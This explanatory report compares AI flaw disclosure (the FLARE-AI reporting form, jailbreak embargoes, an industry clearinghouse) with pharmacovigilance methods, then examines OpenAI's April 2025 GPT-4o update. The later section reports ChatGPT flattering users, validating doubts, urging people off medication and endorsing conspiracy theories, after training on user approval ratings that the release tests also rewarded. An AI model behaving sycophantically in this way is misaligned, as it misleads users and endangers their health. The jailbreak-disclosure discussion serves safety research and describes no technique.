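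People who send reports wanted a short form, and people who receive them wanted more detail. The small compulsory core and the longer optional path are a compromise. The experts also disagreed about anonymity, which protects reporters but makes it hard to ask them questions. The final version makes contact details optional and explains why they help.

Other changes were smaller. The heading "Policy violations" became "Potential policy violations" because the original could put people off by sounding as if the reporter was admitting to breaking a rule. Academics pointed out that a chatbot that flatters people might do little harm to any one person but a great deal across society, so the form now asks about individual and societal harm separately.

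Most of the experts came from North America and Europe. More importantly, a consultation can show that experts find a form sensible, but not that it works. When they published the paper, Longpre and colleagues had not measured whether FLARE-AI led to more reports or whether companies fixed flaws sooner, and they left both questions to future research.

### The danger of telling everyone

A report that goes to a dozen organisations can leak from any of them. If, for illustration, each independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22. In this case, a leak could give a terrorist a working method before any of the companies had blocked it.

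Telling only one company is also risky, because the others stay exposed until they learn of the jailbreak. Which risk is greater depends on how hard the jailbreak was to find. If the researcher combined a few public techniques, other people are probably doing the same, and there is little to gain from keeping the jailbreak from companies that could fix it. If it took months of specialist work, it makes more sense to tell a smaller group at first.

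A draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic developed with other companies and published in 2026, takes this into account by rating a jailbreak as more severe if attackers can easily obtain the technique. Scores on this measure range from zero for a technique that a trusted reporter has kept confidential to the highest mark for one that is already public, so a careless disclosure would raise the jailbreak's severity rating.

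FLARE-AI does not store reports, so attackers can't steal a collection of unfixed flaws from it. It is also designed to send developers the full technical details and to send incident databases only what is fit to publish. But the website preselects likely recipients, including databases, and a hurried reporter may accept the whole list. For any flaw that a criminal could use, it would be safer to select only the affected developers and one coordinator until there is a fix or a deadline has passed.

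Many flaws need no embargo. Learning that a hiring model marks down women doesn't help anyone do harm, and job applicants would benefit from knowing. Under the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developers get advance notice of flaws that malicious people could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks among these flaws but puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. FLARE-AI's question about bad intentions divides reports in roughly the same way.

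### Whether competitors will cooperate

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A company gains little by warning a rival, and the warning would involve admitting that its own safeguards failed.

A developer may prefer not to receive a flaw report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because people who later sue it could use the documents to show negligence. They suggest this as one possible reason the report to SpaceXAI went unanswered, though an overworked safety team would explain it just as well.

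The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets members such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about flaws privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others.

FLARE-AI partly avoids the problem, because the researcher sends the report directly to each company. But the researcher has to know which companies to choose. As McIlvenny told Carnegie Mellon University, someone who spots a flaw in one system isn't checking all the other vendors, or the many businesses that build products on their models. A company that receives the report can still ignore it.

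Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go further and propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept jailbreaks all year round, grade them by a common standard and notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish and would pay them a bounty from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its models.

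The grading and the published figures are the most valuable parts of the proposal. Each company now decides for itself how serious a jailbreak is, usually by unpublished criteria, and has an interest in deciding that it is minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several frontier developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that even there, the companies dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixing them. The proposal's weak point is its funding, because a clearinghouse that relied on voluntary payments from AI companies would find it awkward to embarrass them.

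### FLARE-AI since its launch

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July 2026. It could prepare reports for dozens of organisations but deliver them only to the few that had agreed to receive them, and the team was working to connect the rest. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described it as an early-stage project that depended on AI companies choosing to take part. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have used it.

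The most useful connection so far is to CERT/CC's online platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University, AI security specialists review the reports that arrive there and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign a CVE identifier and publish a note warning users of the affected products.

This gives FLARE-AI something close to the coordination centre in the 2025 proposal, at least for security problems. But CERT/CC can't make companies accept jailbreak reports or protect the people who send them. Our researcher could now reach CERT/CC through one form, but would probably still have to write to most of the four companies separately, after reading each one's rules.

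## How drug safety surveillance finds harms that trials missed

The researcher with the jailbreak could be sure that the chatbots had a flaw, but a single case is rarely enough to be sure that a drug caused a suspected side effect. Pharmacovigilance therefore pools many doubtful cases.

Much of the system grew out of disasters. Gailmard and colleagues recount how more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had sold without safety testing. In 1938 Congress began requiring manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug. Thalidomide, a sedative, later caused severe birth defects. A 1962 law made American drug companies report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a programme for countries to share individual reports, according to *Artificial intelligence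 in pharmacovigilance* (2025) by CIOMS, an international council of medical organisations.

### What a trial can miss

Before a new drug goes on sale, its maker tests it on volunteers, usually comparing them with people who get a placebo or an older treatment. These trials generally have no more than 3,000 participants (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*).

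Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it, and 3,000 people take it in a trial. The chance that none of them has liver failure is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The company would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If five million people take the drug after its approval, about 500 will have liver failure.

A trial may record a few cases of a harm without showing that the drug caused them. RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a July 1999 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the results of the trials before the vaccine's approval. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another,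 compared with one of 4,633 infants in the control group. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still occur in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was enough for the vaccine's label to mention intussusception as a possible reaction.

Trials also miss harms that take a long time to appear. A six-month trial can't detect a cancer that develops after five years, however many people take part.

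Other harms affect only certain patients. If 2% of the 3,000 people given a drug in a trial have kidney disease, the trial includes 60 such patients. A reaction that affects one in 100 of these patients would have about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of not occurring in any of the 60. In practice there may be fewer than 60, because trials often exclude the very old, people with several illnesses and people who take other drugs. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) investigated cases of elderly people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Reports from the agency's database were central to the assessment, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

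### From a suspicion to a report

Suppose a doctor prescribes a new arthritis drug and the patient's skin turns yellow, a sign of liver trouble. The doctor or the patient can report this to the regulator or the drug's maker, and nobody has to prove that the drug was the cause. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), who both work at the FDA, explain in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance* that a company must prepare a report for the agency once it has four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse reaction.

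A good report of a suspected side effect includes details such as the dose, the dates of treatment, the batch number, the patient's other medicines and what happened afterwards. The company contacts the reporter for any missing details. It also decides whether the event was serious and whether the drug's label already mentions it. Serious events include death, danger to life, a hospital stay and lasting disability.

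In the United States, doctors and patients may report a drug reaction but don't have to. Manufacturers do, and the deadline depends on the kind of event:

| Where | What the manufacturer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious suspected reactions | 15 days |
| European Union | Non-serious suspected reactions | 90 days |
| United States | Events that are serious and not on the label | 15 days |
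| United States | Other events | In a summary every quarter for three years after approval, then every year |

The duty to report doesn't depend on whether the company agrees that its drug was to blame. But it starts only when the company hears of a case, so somebody still has to notice a possible connection. Gailmard and colleagues note that American doctors who report voluntarily have some protection from civil lawsuits. These doctors also have less to confess than a pilot who has broken a rule, since they are usually reporting a problem with somebody else's product.

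Who submits reports varies a good deal between countries. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) compared four large databases, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines. Consumers made 53% of the reports in the FDA's main database and physicians made 25%. In Japan's database, physicians made about 71%.

### Coding and pooling

One doctor may write "jaundice", another "yellow skin" and a third "abnormal liver tests". Staff have to translate these into standard terms before anybody can count the cases. Most regulators use a dictionary called MedDRA, which has five levels, from very specific terms up to whole organ systems, as *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* describes. An analyst who counts only a narrow term may split one problem into several small ones that nobody notices, while a broad category can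 hide a rare and dangerous reaction among common mild ones.

The coded report then goes into a national or regional database. These have become very large:

| Database | Run by | Reports at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the WHO | 42.4 million |
| EudraVigilance | EMA | 31.3 million |
| FAERS | FDA | 26.3 million |
| VAERS (vaccines only) | CDC and FDA | 2.7 million |
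| JADER | Japan's medicines agency | 0.9 million |

Adding these figures would count many patients several times. Countries pass their reports to VigiBase, and Panajotovikj and Mestres found that VigiBase contained more than half of the reports in FAERS. The patient, the doctor and the manufacturer may also report the same case. EMA counts updates to a case as separate reports, so its 31.3 million reports describe only 17.9 million cases. In 2025, its staff examined about 203,000 pairs of possible duplicates.

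The FDA is merging the seven databases in which it had been processing about six million reports a year, on products from drugs to pet food. On 11 March 2026 it moved the FAERS data to a new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals*. The FDA says the new system will publish reports in real time instead of every quarter. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* explains that the change affects how people see vaccine reports but not how they submit them.

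### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts can't read millions of reports, so they use statistics to decide where to look first. They search for a **signal**, a pattern that suggests a new link between a product and a harm strongly enough to justify investigation.

They can't simply calculate how often a drug causes liver injury, because the database contains people who had a problem and not the many who took the drug without one. Instead they can ask whether liver injury makes up an unusually large share of the reports on that drug. Suppose a small database contains 20,000 reports, each about one drug:

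| | Liver injury | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arthritis drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 200 | *d* = 19,600 | 19,800 |

The **proportional reporting ratio** (PRR) is the share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (20/200) / (200/19,800) ≈ 9.9

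Liver injury accounts for 10% of the reports on the arthritis drug but only about 1% of the reports on other drugs.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) tested the method on British data and set three minimum conditions that analysts still commonly use: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. If they were unrelated, about 2.2 of the arthritis drug's 200 reports would mention liver injury. The actual number is 20, which gives a chi-squared value of about 147, far above the minimum. A value of 4 is much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce one at least that high roughly one time in 20.

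Some analysts instead require at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR that lies entirely above 1, a method listed in EMA's catalogue of studies. For the arthritis drug, the interval runs from about 6.4 to 15.3.

The PRR calculation does not include the **denominator**, the number of people who took the drug, so a PRR of 9.9 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury 9.9 times as likely. The 20 cases could have come from 10,000 users or 10 million, and the ratio would be the same.

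The ratio also depends on what else people report. Suppose the arthritis drug also upsets people's stomachs, and 800 of them report it. Liver injury now accounts for 20 of 1,000 reports, or 2%. The PRR falls to 1.98, just below the test's threshold, even though the drug is as dangerous to the liver as before.

A high ratio also doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction. Reports about a diabetes drug, for example, will mention complications of diabetes unusually often because the people taking it have diabetes. When Evans and colleagues applied their three conditions to 15 new drugs with many reports, 481 combinations of drug and reaction met them. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The other 17%, or about 80 combinations, needed a closer look, and a small team can investigate that many.

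### Reading the cases

Experts then read the individual reports. They check whether the illness began after the treatment, whether the timing makes biological sense, and whether another disease or drug could explain it. If a patient's liver injury improved after they stopped taking the drug, that suggests the drug caused it, and a relapse after restarting the drug is stronger evidence. This evidence isn't available for every harm. Stopping a drug can't reverse a fatal stroke, and doctors shouldn't restart a drug that may have destroyed someone's liver just to test whether it was the cause.

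The experts can then put each case into a category, from "certain" to "unlikely", or into a separate category if the case lacks information. Ball and Dal Pan say the classification still depends mainly on expert judgement, and that the FDA has not been able to define the reasoning precisely enough for a computer to do it.

Most possible signals lead to no action. The EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 of them in 2025, two-thirds of which came from screening its database and most of the rest from medical journals. They closed 894 and sent 33 to the agency's safety committee. National regulators sent another 27. Of these 60 signals, 26 led the committee to recommend changes to the information that comes with the medicine, and 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year. The new warnings ranged in seriousness from blood cancers with clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, to longer eyelashes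 with a cancer drug.

A warning is the mildest response. Regulators can also write to doctors, restrict a drug to certain patients, require regular blood tests or take the drug off the market. The choice depends on the drug's benefits as well as its risks, since doctors may reasonably accept a danger in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a headache pill.

The EU also tried asking manufacturers to look for signals in its database. From 2018 to 2025, companies sent regulators 61 notices of possible signals for a selected group of drugs. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one, and the EU has ended the pilot. Perhaps the companies didn't much want to find problems, or regulators had already found the important ones. Either way, the pilot gives little reason to leave the search to manufacturers.

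### RotaShield: a cluster of 15

The FDA licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998. Because cases of intussusception had occurred in the trials, government advisers asked for it to be monitored, and officials reviewed the vaccine reports early. By June 1999, VAERS had received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield, compared with four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to CDC's later account, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*.

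By 7 July there were 15 reports, which was unremarkable on its own. Before the vaccine existed, about 51 of every 100,000 infants in New York went to hospital with intussusception each year. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses of the vaccine. Counting one week after each dose, that is about 28,800 infant-years, enough to expect about 15 cases by coincidence. VAERS had received only 11 reports of infants who were vaccinated before June and fell ill within a week.

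These figures would have been reassuring if doctors had reported every case, but CDC knew that many cases go unreported, so the true number could be much higher. The timing was suspicious too. Thirteen of the 15 infants fell ill after their first dose, and 11 showed symptoms between three and five days after a dose. Coincidental cases should be spread more evenly over time. Doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine when the illness comes soon after it, but that would not explain why none of the reported illnesses began in the first two days.

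To calculate rates, the CDC then used records from Kaiser Permanente, a health organisation in northern California, showing which infants had received the vaccine and which had gone to hospital. In the week after vaccination, the rate of intussusception was 5.7 times that of unvaccinated infants, after adjusting for age. But Kaiser had only three cases among vaccinated infants at any time after vaccination, and the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50, so the vaccine could have had no effect or a very large one. Early figures from Minnesota showed a similar rate in the first week.

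None of this was conclusive, but on 16 July the CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November while it collected more data. This was sensible because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting would do little harm. The manufacturer stopped distributing the vaccine.

Larger studies soon confirmed that the vaccine raised the risk of intussusception. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not, and found that the risk was 37 times as high three to seven days after the first dose. Another used health organisations' records to follow 463,277 children, and found that the risk in those days was 30 times as high. Their estimates of the extra risk ranged from one in 11,000 vaccinated infants to one in 5,000. On 22 October the government's advisers withdrew their recommendation, and the manufacturer recalled the vaccine.

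CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* notes that other countries might reasonably decide differently. Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 children a year in the United States and about 600,000 worldwide. A vaccine that causes bowel obstruction in one in 10,000 infants could still save many lives where the disease is common and hospitals are scarce.

### Rofecoxib: a danger hidden among ordinary heart attacks

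Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis and other conditions. Millions of people took it, and many of them were already at risk of a heart attack because of their age.

The warning came in 2000 from a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, which found more heart attacks among those on rofecoxib than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it was hard to tell whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

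A second trial, which Merck had designed to find out whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, linked the drug to heart attacks and strokes. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier et al., 2005) reported on 2,586 people, about half of whom took a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo. The rate was nearly twice as high on rofecoxib, at 1.50 per 100 people per year against 0.78. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

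In these studies, rofecoxib caused about 72 extra events a year for every 10,000 people, whereas the RotaShield vaccine caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants. Yet the vaccine's harm was much easier to spot from individual reports.

How easily doctors' reports reveal a harm depends on how common the illness is without the product. If a vaccine makes an illness 30 times as likely for a few days, then 29 of every 30 cases in those days are due to the vaccine, and a doctor who blames it will almost always be right. If a drug makes heart attacks and strokes 1.92 times as likely, only about 48% of the cases among its users are due to the drug, and a doctor who blames it will be right only about half the time. Few doctors would report these cases. The database would also already contain many heart attacks among people on other drugs, which would keep the proportional reporting ratio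 (PRR) low.

Spontaneous reports, which people send in on their own initiative, work best for harms that are rare without the product. The harm only has to be rare over a short period. About one American infant in 2,000 had intussusception each year, but only about one in 100,000 in any particular week, so a cluster a few days after vaccination stood out. For harms that are common without the product, or that appear years later, investigators need a comparison group.

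### Too few reports, and then too many

Most reactions never reach a regulator. Doctors are busy, don't suspect the drug, or assume that somebody else has already reported the problem. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. For RotaShield, CDC estimates that only about half of the cases went unreported, perhaps because the illness was severe, came soon after the vaccine and was already on the label.

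Uneven reporting can distort the PRR. Doctors tend to report severe reactions more often than mild ones, and reactions to new drugs more often than reactions to old ones. If they reported one in ten of every kind of reaction to every drug, the PRR would be the same as if they reported them all, because every count would shrink by the same factor.

Publicity also affects reporting. Suppose a newspaper article about the arthritis drug prompts 20 more people to report liver injuries. The drug now has 40 such reports out of 220, and its PRR rises from 9.9 to 18, even though the risk of liver injury hasn't changed. An analyst who didn't know about the article might think the problem was getting worse.

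After the CDC's announcement about RotaShield, the number of reports rose from 15 to 112 by the end of the year, all about infants who fell ill before mid-August. Medical records or doctors confirmed 98 of these cases. Most of the reports prompted by the publicity were therefore of real bowel obstructions, although some would have happened without the vaccine. The publicity made the count more complete, but it also meant that the count couldn't be used to judge whether the danger was rising.

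The largest surge came with COVID-19 vaccines, which account for 58% of all reports in VAERS. Billions of doses worldwide, special reporting duties and intense public interest all contributed, but report counts alone can't show how much each did. Panajotovikj and Mestres excluded these reports from their PRR calculations because such a large block of similar reports changes the baseline for every other product.

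### Searching health records

Researchers can avoid both problems by using **active surveillance** instead of waiting for reports. They use health records to find out who in a defined group received a product, then count how many people with and without it later fell ill. Doctors record a heart attack they treat whether or not anyone suspects a drug, so news coverage affects the count much less. The records also supply the denominator.

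The CDC set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink with several large health organisations in 1990. Kaiser's data on RotaShield show why one organisation may not be enough. Kaiser had 9,802 vaccinated infants, too few for a clear result, whereas the later study had 56,253 and its result was very clear.

In 2008, the FDA started its Sentinel Initiative, which covers drugs and other medical products. Insurers and health organisations keep their patients' records on their own computers, in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, which they run, and they send back mostly totals instead of individual records. This lets the agency study a very large population without collecting everybody's medical history in one place. Gailmard and colleagues point out that Sentinel began with a narrow set of harms and expanded later, and they recommend that a new system do the same.

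Analysts can use the Datalink to check a new vaccine repeatedly as data arrive, which gives an earlier warning than one study at the end. But if a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeating it every week raises the overall chance well above 5%. Analysts therefore use sequential methods, which require stronger evidence at each check to keep the overall chance low.

Health records also have limits, because people who receive a drug usually differ from people who don't. Patients on a strong painkiller may be older, heavier and less active than other people, and so more likely to have a heart attack whatever they take. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but not for unrecorded ones. In a randomised trial, such as the one that settled the rofecoxib question, researchers assign the drug at random, so the groups should be similar in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics.

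The records also contain only what patients tell their doctors and what doctors enter as codes. Researchers usually have to choose a harm before they can count it, so spontaneous reports are still useful for suggesting which harms to study. Ball and Dal Pan expect reports to remain an early warning system, especially for rare events. With RotaShield, a handful of doctors and parents alerted the CDC to the illness, and the health records then showed how often the vaccine caused it.

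## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the case for pooling user reports

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. People soon posted examples online of ChatGPT agreeing with almost anything they said. Some were funny, but Dai and colleagues mention others in which ChatGPT encouraged users to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories.

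According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published first.

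**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Many such answers would be hard to object to individually. Telling somebody that their business plan sounds exciting is fine, but it becomes a problem if ChatGPT says so about nearly every plan and some of the people who hear it are manic and about to spend their savings. OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave discouraged sycophancy, so the tendency was a flaw, but it took many answers to reveal it.

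### What the tests had shown

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The new version did well on the company's standard sets of test questions. In an **A/B test**, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the small number of people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

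The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it largely measured approval. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well.

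Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, including personality problems, as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance. Willison (2025), a programmer who had found OpenAI's first account thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October, adds emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for new models.

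### Earlier signs on Reddit

The April update was easy to notice because ChatGPT changed suddenly. A slower change could do as much harm without causing an outcry. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, an outside commentary, points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while before the update made the problem worse.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) looked for slower changes in 137,154 posts on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. A program grouped the posts by topic without being given a list of topics in advance. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about feeling attached to ChatGPT rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to rise around May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

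The researchers also asked whether someone watching at the time could have noticed. Their method compares each day's posts with earlier ones and raises an alert when there is good evidence that a topic has grown by more than 5%. Like the sequential methods used for vaccines, it accounts for repeated checks. For posts about therapy, the first alert would have come on 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update. OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a possible concern in August 2024, but the researchers found no public action on it until 2025.

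That result depends partly on hindsight. The researchers chose to monitor therapy because they already knew it had become important, and the topics that their program had learned from the first few months of posts would not have produced an alert. More people writing about therapy is also not evidence of harm, since about a fifth of the therapy posts described how ChatGPT had helped. The alert would have been a reason to investigate, much like a signal in a drug database.

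### Pooling reports on purpose

Nobody designed Reddit for reporting flaws. **Aggregated individual reporting**, which Dai, Raji, Recht and Chen proposed in 2025 and revised in June 2026, is a plan for a system that would be. It involves:

- an **evaluated system**, the particular product that people report on, such as ChatGPT;
- an **affected population**, which may include users' families as well as the users themselves;
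- an **administrator**, which collects the reports. This could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or a charity.

People report their own bad experiences as they happen. The administrator combines the reports to learn how the product behaves and acts on certain results. In one example from Dai and colleagues, OpenAI learns from pooled reports that a new model is dangerously sycophantic, goes back to the old one and reviews why its own tests missed the problem.

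They argue that flaw disclosure, including the 2025 plan that led to FLARE-AI, sometimes covers the first step but not the other two. Because a bug bounty handles reports one at a time, the company that runs it has no overall result to act on. The judges at DEF CON wanted evidence of patterns, but each reporter had to supply it alone. Under the pooled system, someone could report a single unsettling answer without proving anything more. The two approaches can still share a reporting form and much of their other infrastructure.

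Dai and colleagues compare two American databases to show that pooling reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no law or enforcement action that came from patterns in these complaints, although academics have found some worrying patterns. Officials who run VAERS, the vaccine database, routinely look for patterns and have found many side effects. Banks and vaccines differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much, but it suggests that answering every complaint does not replace analysing them together.

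It is difficult to decide who should administer the reports. A developer knows which version each user had and can withdraw it at once, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside body can embarrass the developer, but it has little information beyond the reports and often runs out of money. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used volunteers' reports to show that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for the videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

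### Finding the groups at greatest risk

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out the statistics for one kind of pattern, in which a product harms some groups more than others. They compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the product's users. If teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but send 40% of the reports about emotional dependence, they are over-represented by a factor of four.

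The chatbot may be worse for teenagers, or teenagers may simply complain more. Let β be the factor by which a group is over-represented, and let *b* be the most by which its number of reports per case of harm could exceed the average. Then:

relative risk ≥ β / *b*

If a group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75, and sends at most 1.25 times as many reports per case as the average, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If it might send 1.75 times as many, the reports are no evidence of extra risk. The administrator can't determine *b* from the reports alone, so they have to estimate it from other information or assume a value.

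The administrator will also want to check for problems after every report without raising too many false alarms. One version of the test treats this as a series of bets. For each group, a computer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the group's share of reports is above some limit, such as twice its share of users. For the teenagers the limit is 20%. Suppose each report from a teenager multiplies the computer's money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20% of reports come from teenagers, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If 40% do, the money tends to grow, typically reaching $290 after about 80 reports.

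The chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $290 is at most one in 290. An administrator who tests 29 groups and waits for $290 before raising an alarm about any of them therefore has at most a 10% chance of raising a false one. (In the real test, the computer changes the size of its bets as reports come in.) An alarm counts as false only if the group's share of reports was not really above the limit, so the test cannot rule out that the group just complains more.

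Dai and colleagues tried this on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They fed in the reports in order of arrival, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk. The test might have identified them sooner, but the researchers already knew which illness to look for.

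They also used data on American mortgage applications to simulate complaints from rejected applicants, looking for groups that lenders refused unusually often despite healthy finances. At the lowest threshold, the betting test needed roughly 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on who complained. The groups it flagged first had about 1.65 to 1.7 times the average risk. A quicker test was less reliable. In one simulation, where people with the weakest finances complained most, the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the average risk.

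This method would probably not have caught the April update, because sycophancy seems to have affected all kinds of users. But a developer could apply the same arithmetic to versions of a model. If a new version is used in 5% of conversations but receives 20% of the complaints, the developer has good reason to investigate it before releasing it to everyone.

### Algorithmovigilance

Medicine has gone further in adapting drug-safety methods to AI. Embi proposed the word **algorithmovigilance** in 2021 for the monitoring of algorithms' adverse effects in healthcare. Balendran and colleagues took five practices from pharmacovigilance and suggested an equivalent for each:

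| Practice | For a drug | For a medical algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Studies after approval | Safety in larger and more varied groups of patients | Performance at other hospitals and at later dates |
| Case reports | The patient, the drug, the dose and the reaction | Also the version, the hardware and how the system prepared the data |
| Standard terms | A shared dictionary of reactions | Shared terms for models and their data |
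| Finding the cause | Stop the drug, and perhaps restart it | Reproduce the error, then test each part of the system |
| Warnings | A leaflet that lists side effects | A similar document, with risks for each group of patients |

A trial in a large American hospital system suggests that the case reports are the hardest part to get working. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines doctors' comments on a program that listens to appointments and writes the notes. Doctors could comment on any note in the app, but they did so for only 467 of 50,123 appointments (0.93%), and 415 of the 470 doctors never commented.

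The comments were still useful. Of those related to safety, the largest group, 18.5%, concerned medication, such as a wrong dose or a misspelled drug name. The second-largest group was about sleep medicine, but it seems to have come mostly from one specialist who commented often, so the program may be no worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. A lack of comments also doesn't mean that the notes were correct, since a busy doctor may fix a mistake without reporting it. If doctors report so little even with a comment box in front of them, the people running a public reporting system for chatbots should expect most problems to go unreported.

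Other hospitals monitor the algorithms directly. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe work at the Mayo Clinic, which has deployed 17 of its own algorithms in radiology. They note that few hospitals have published their practical experience of monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a shared system in simulated clinical conditions at two sites of Britain's National Health Service. The system tracks an algorithm's inputs and outputs, and how often staff agree with the outputs. Rising agreement could mean that the algorithm has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. Patients' data stay where they are, as in the FDA's Sentinel system.

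### How far a chatbot resembles a drug

Every packet of a drug should contain the same substance at a stated dose, but reports about "ChatGPT" may describe several different products. In the first year of GPT-4o, OpenAI made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT without changing its name. ChatGPT's responses also depend on the prompt, the length of the conversation and any information saved from earlier conversations.

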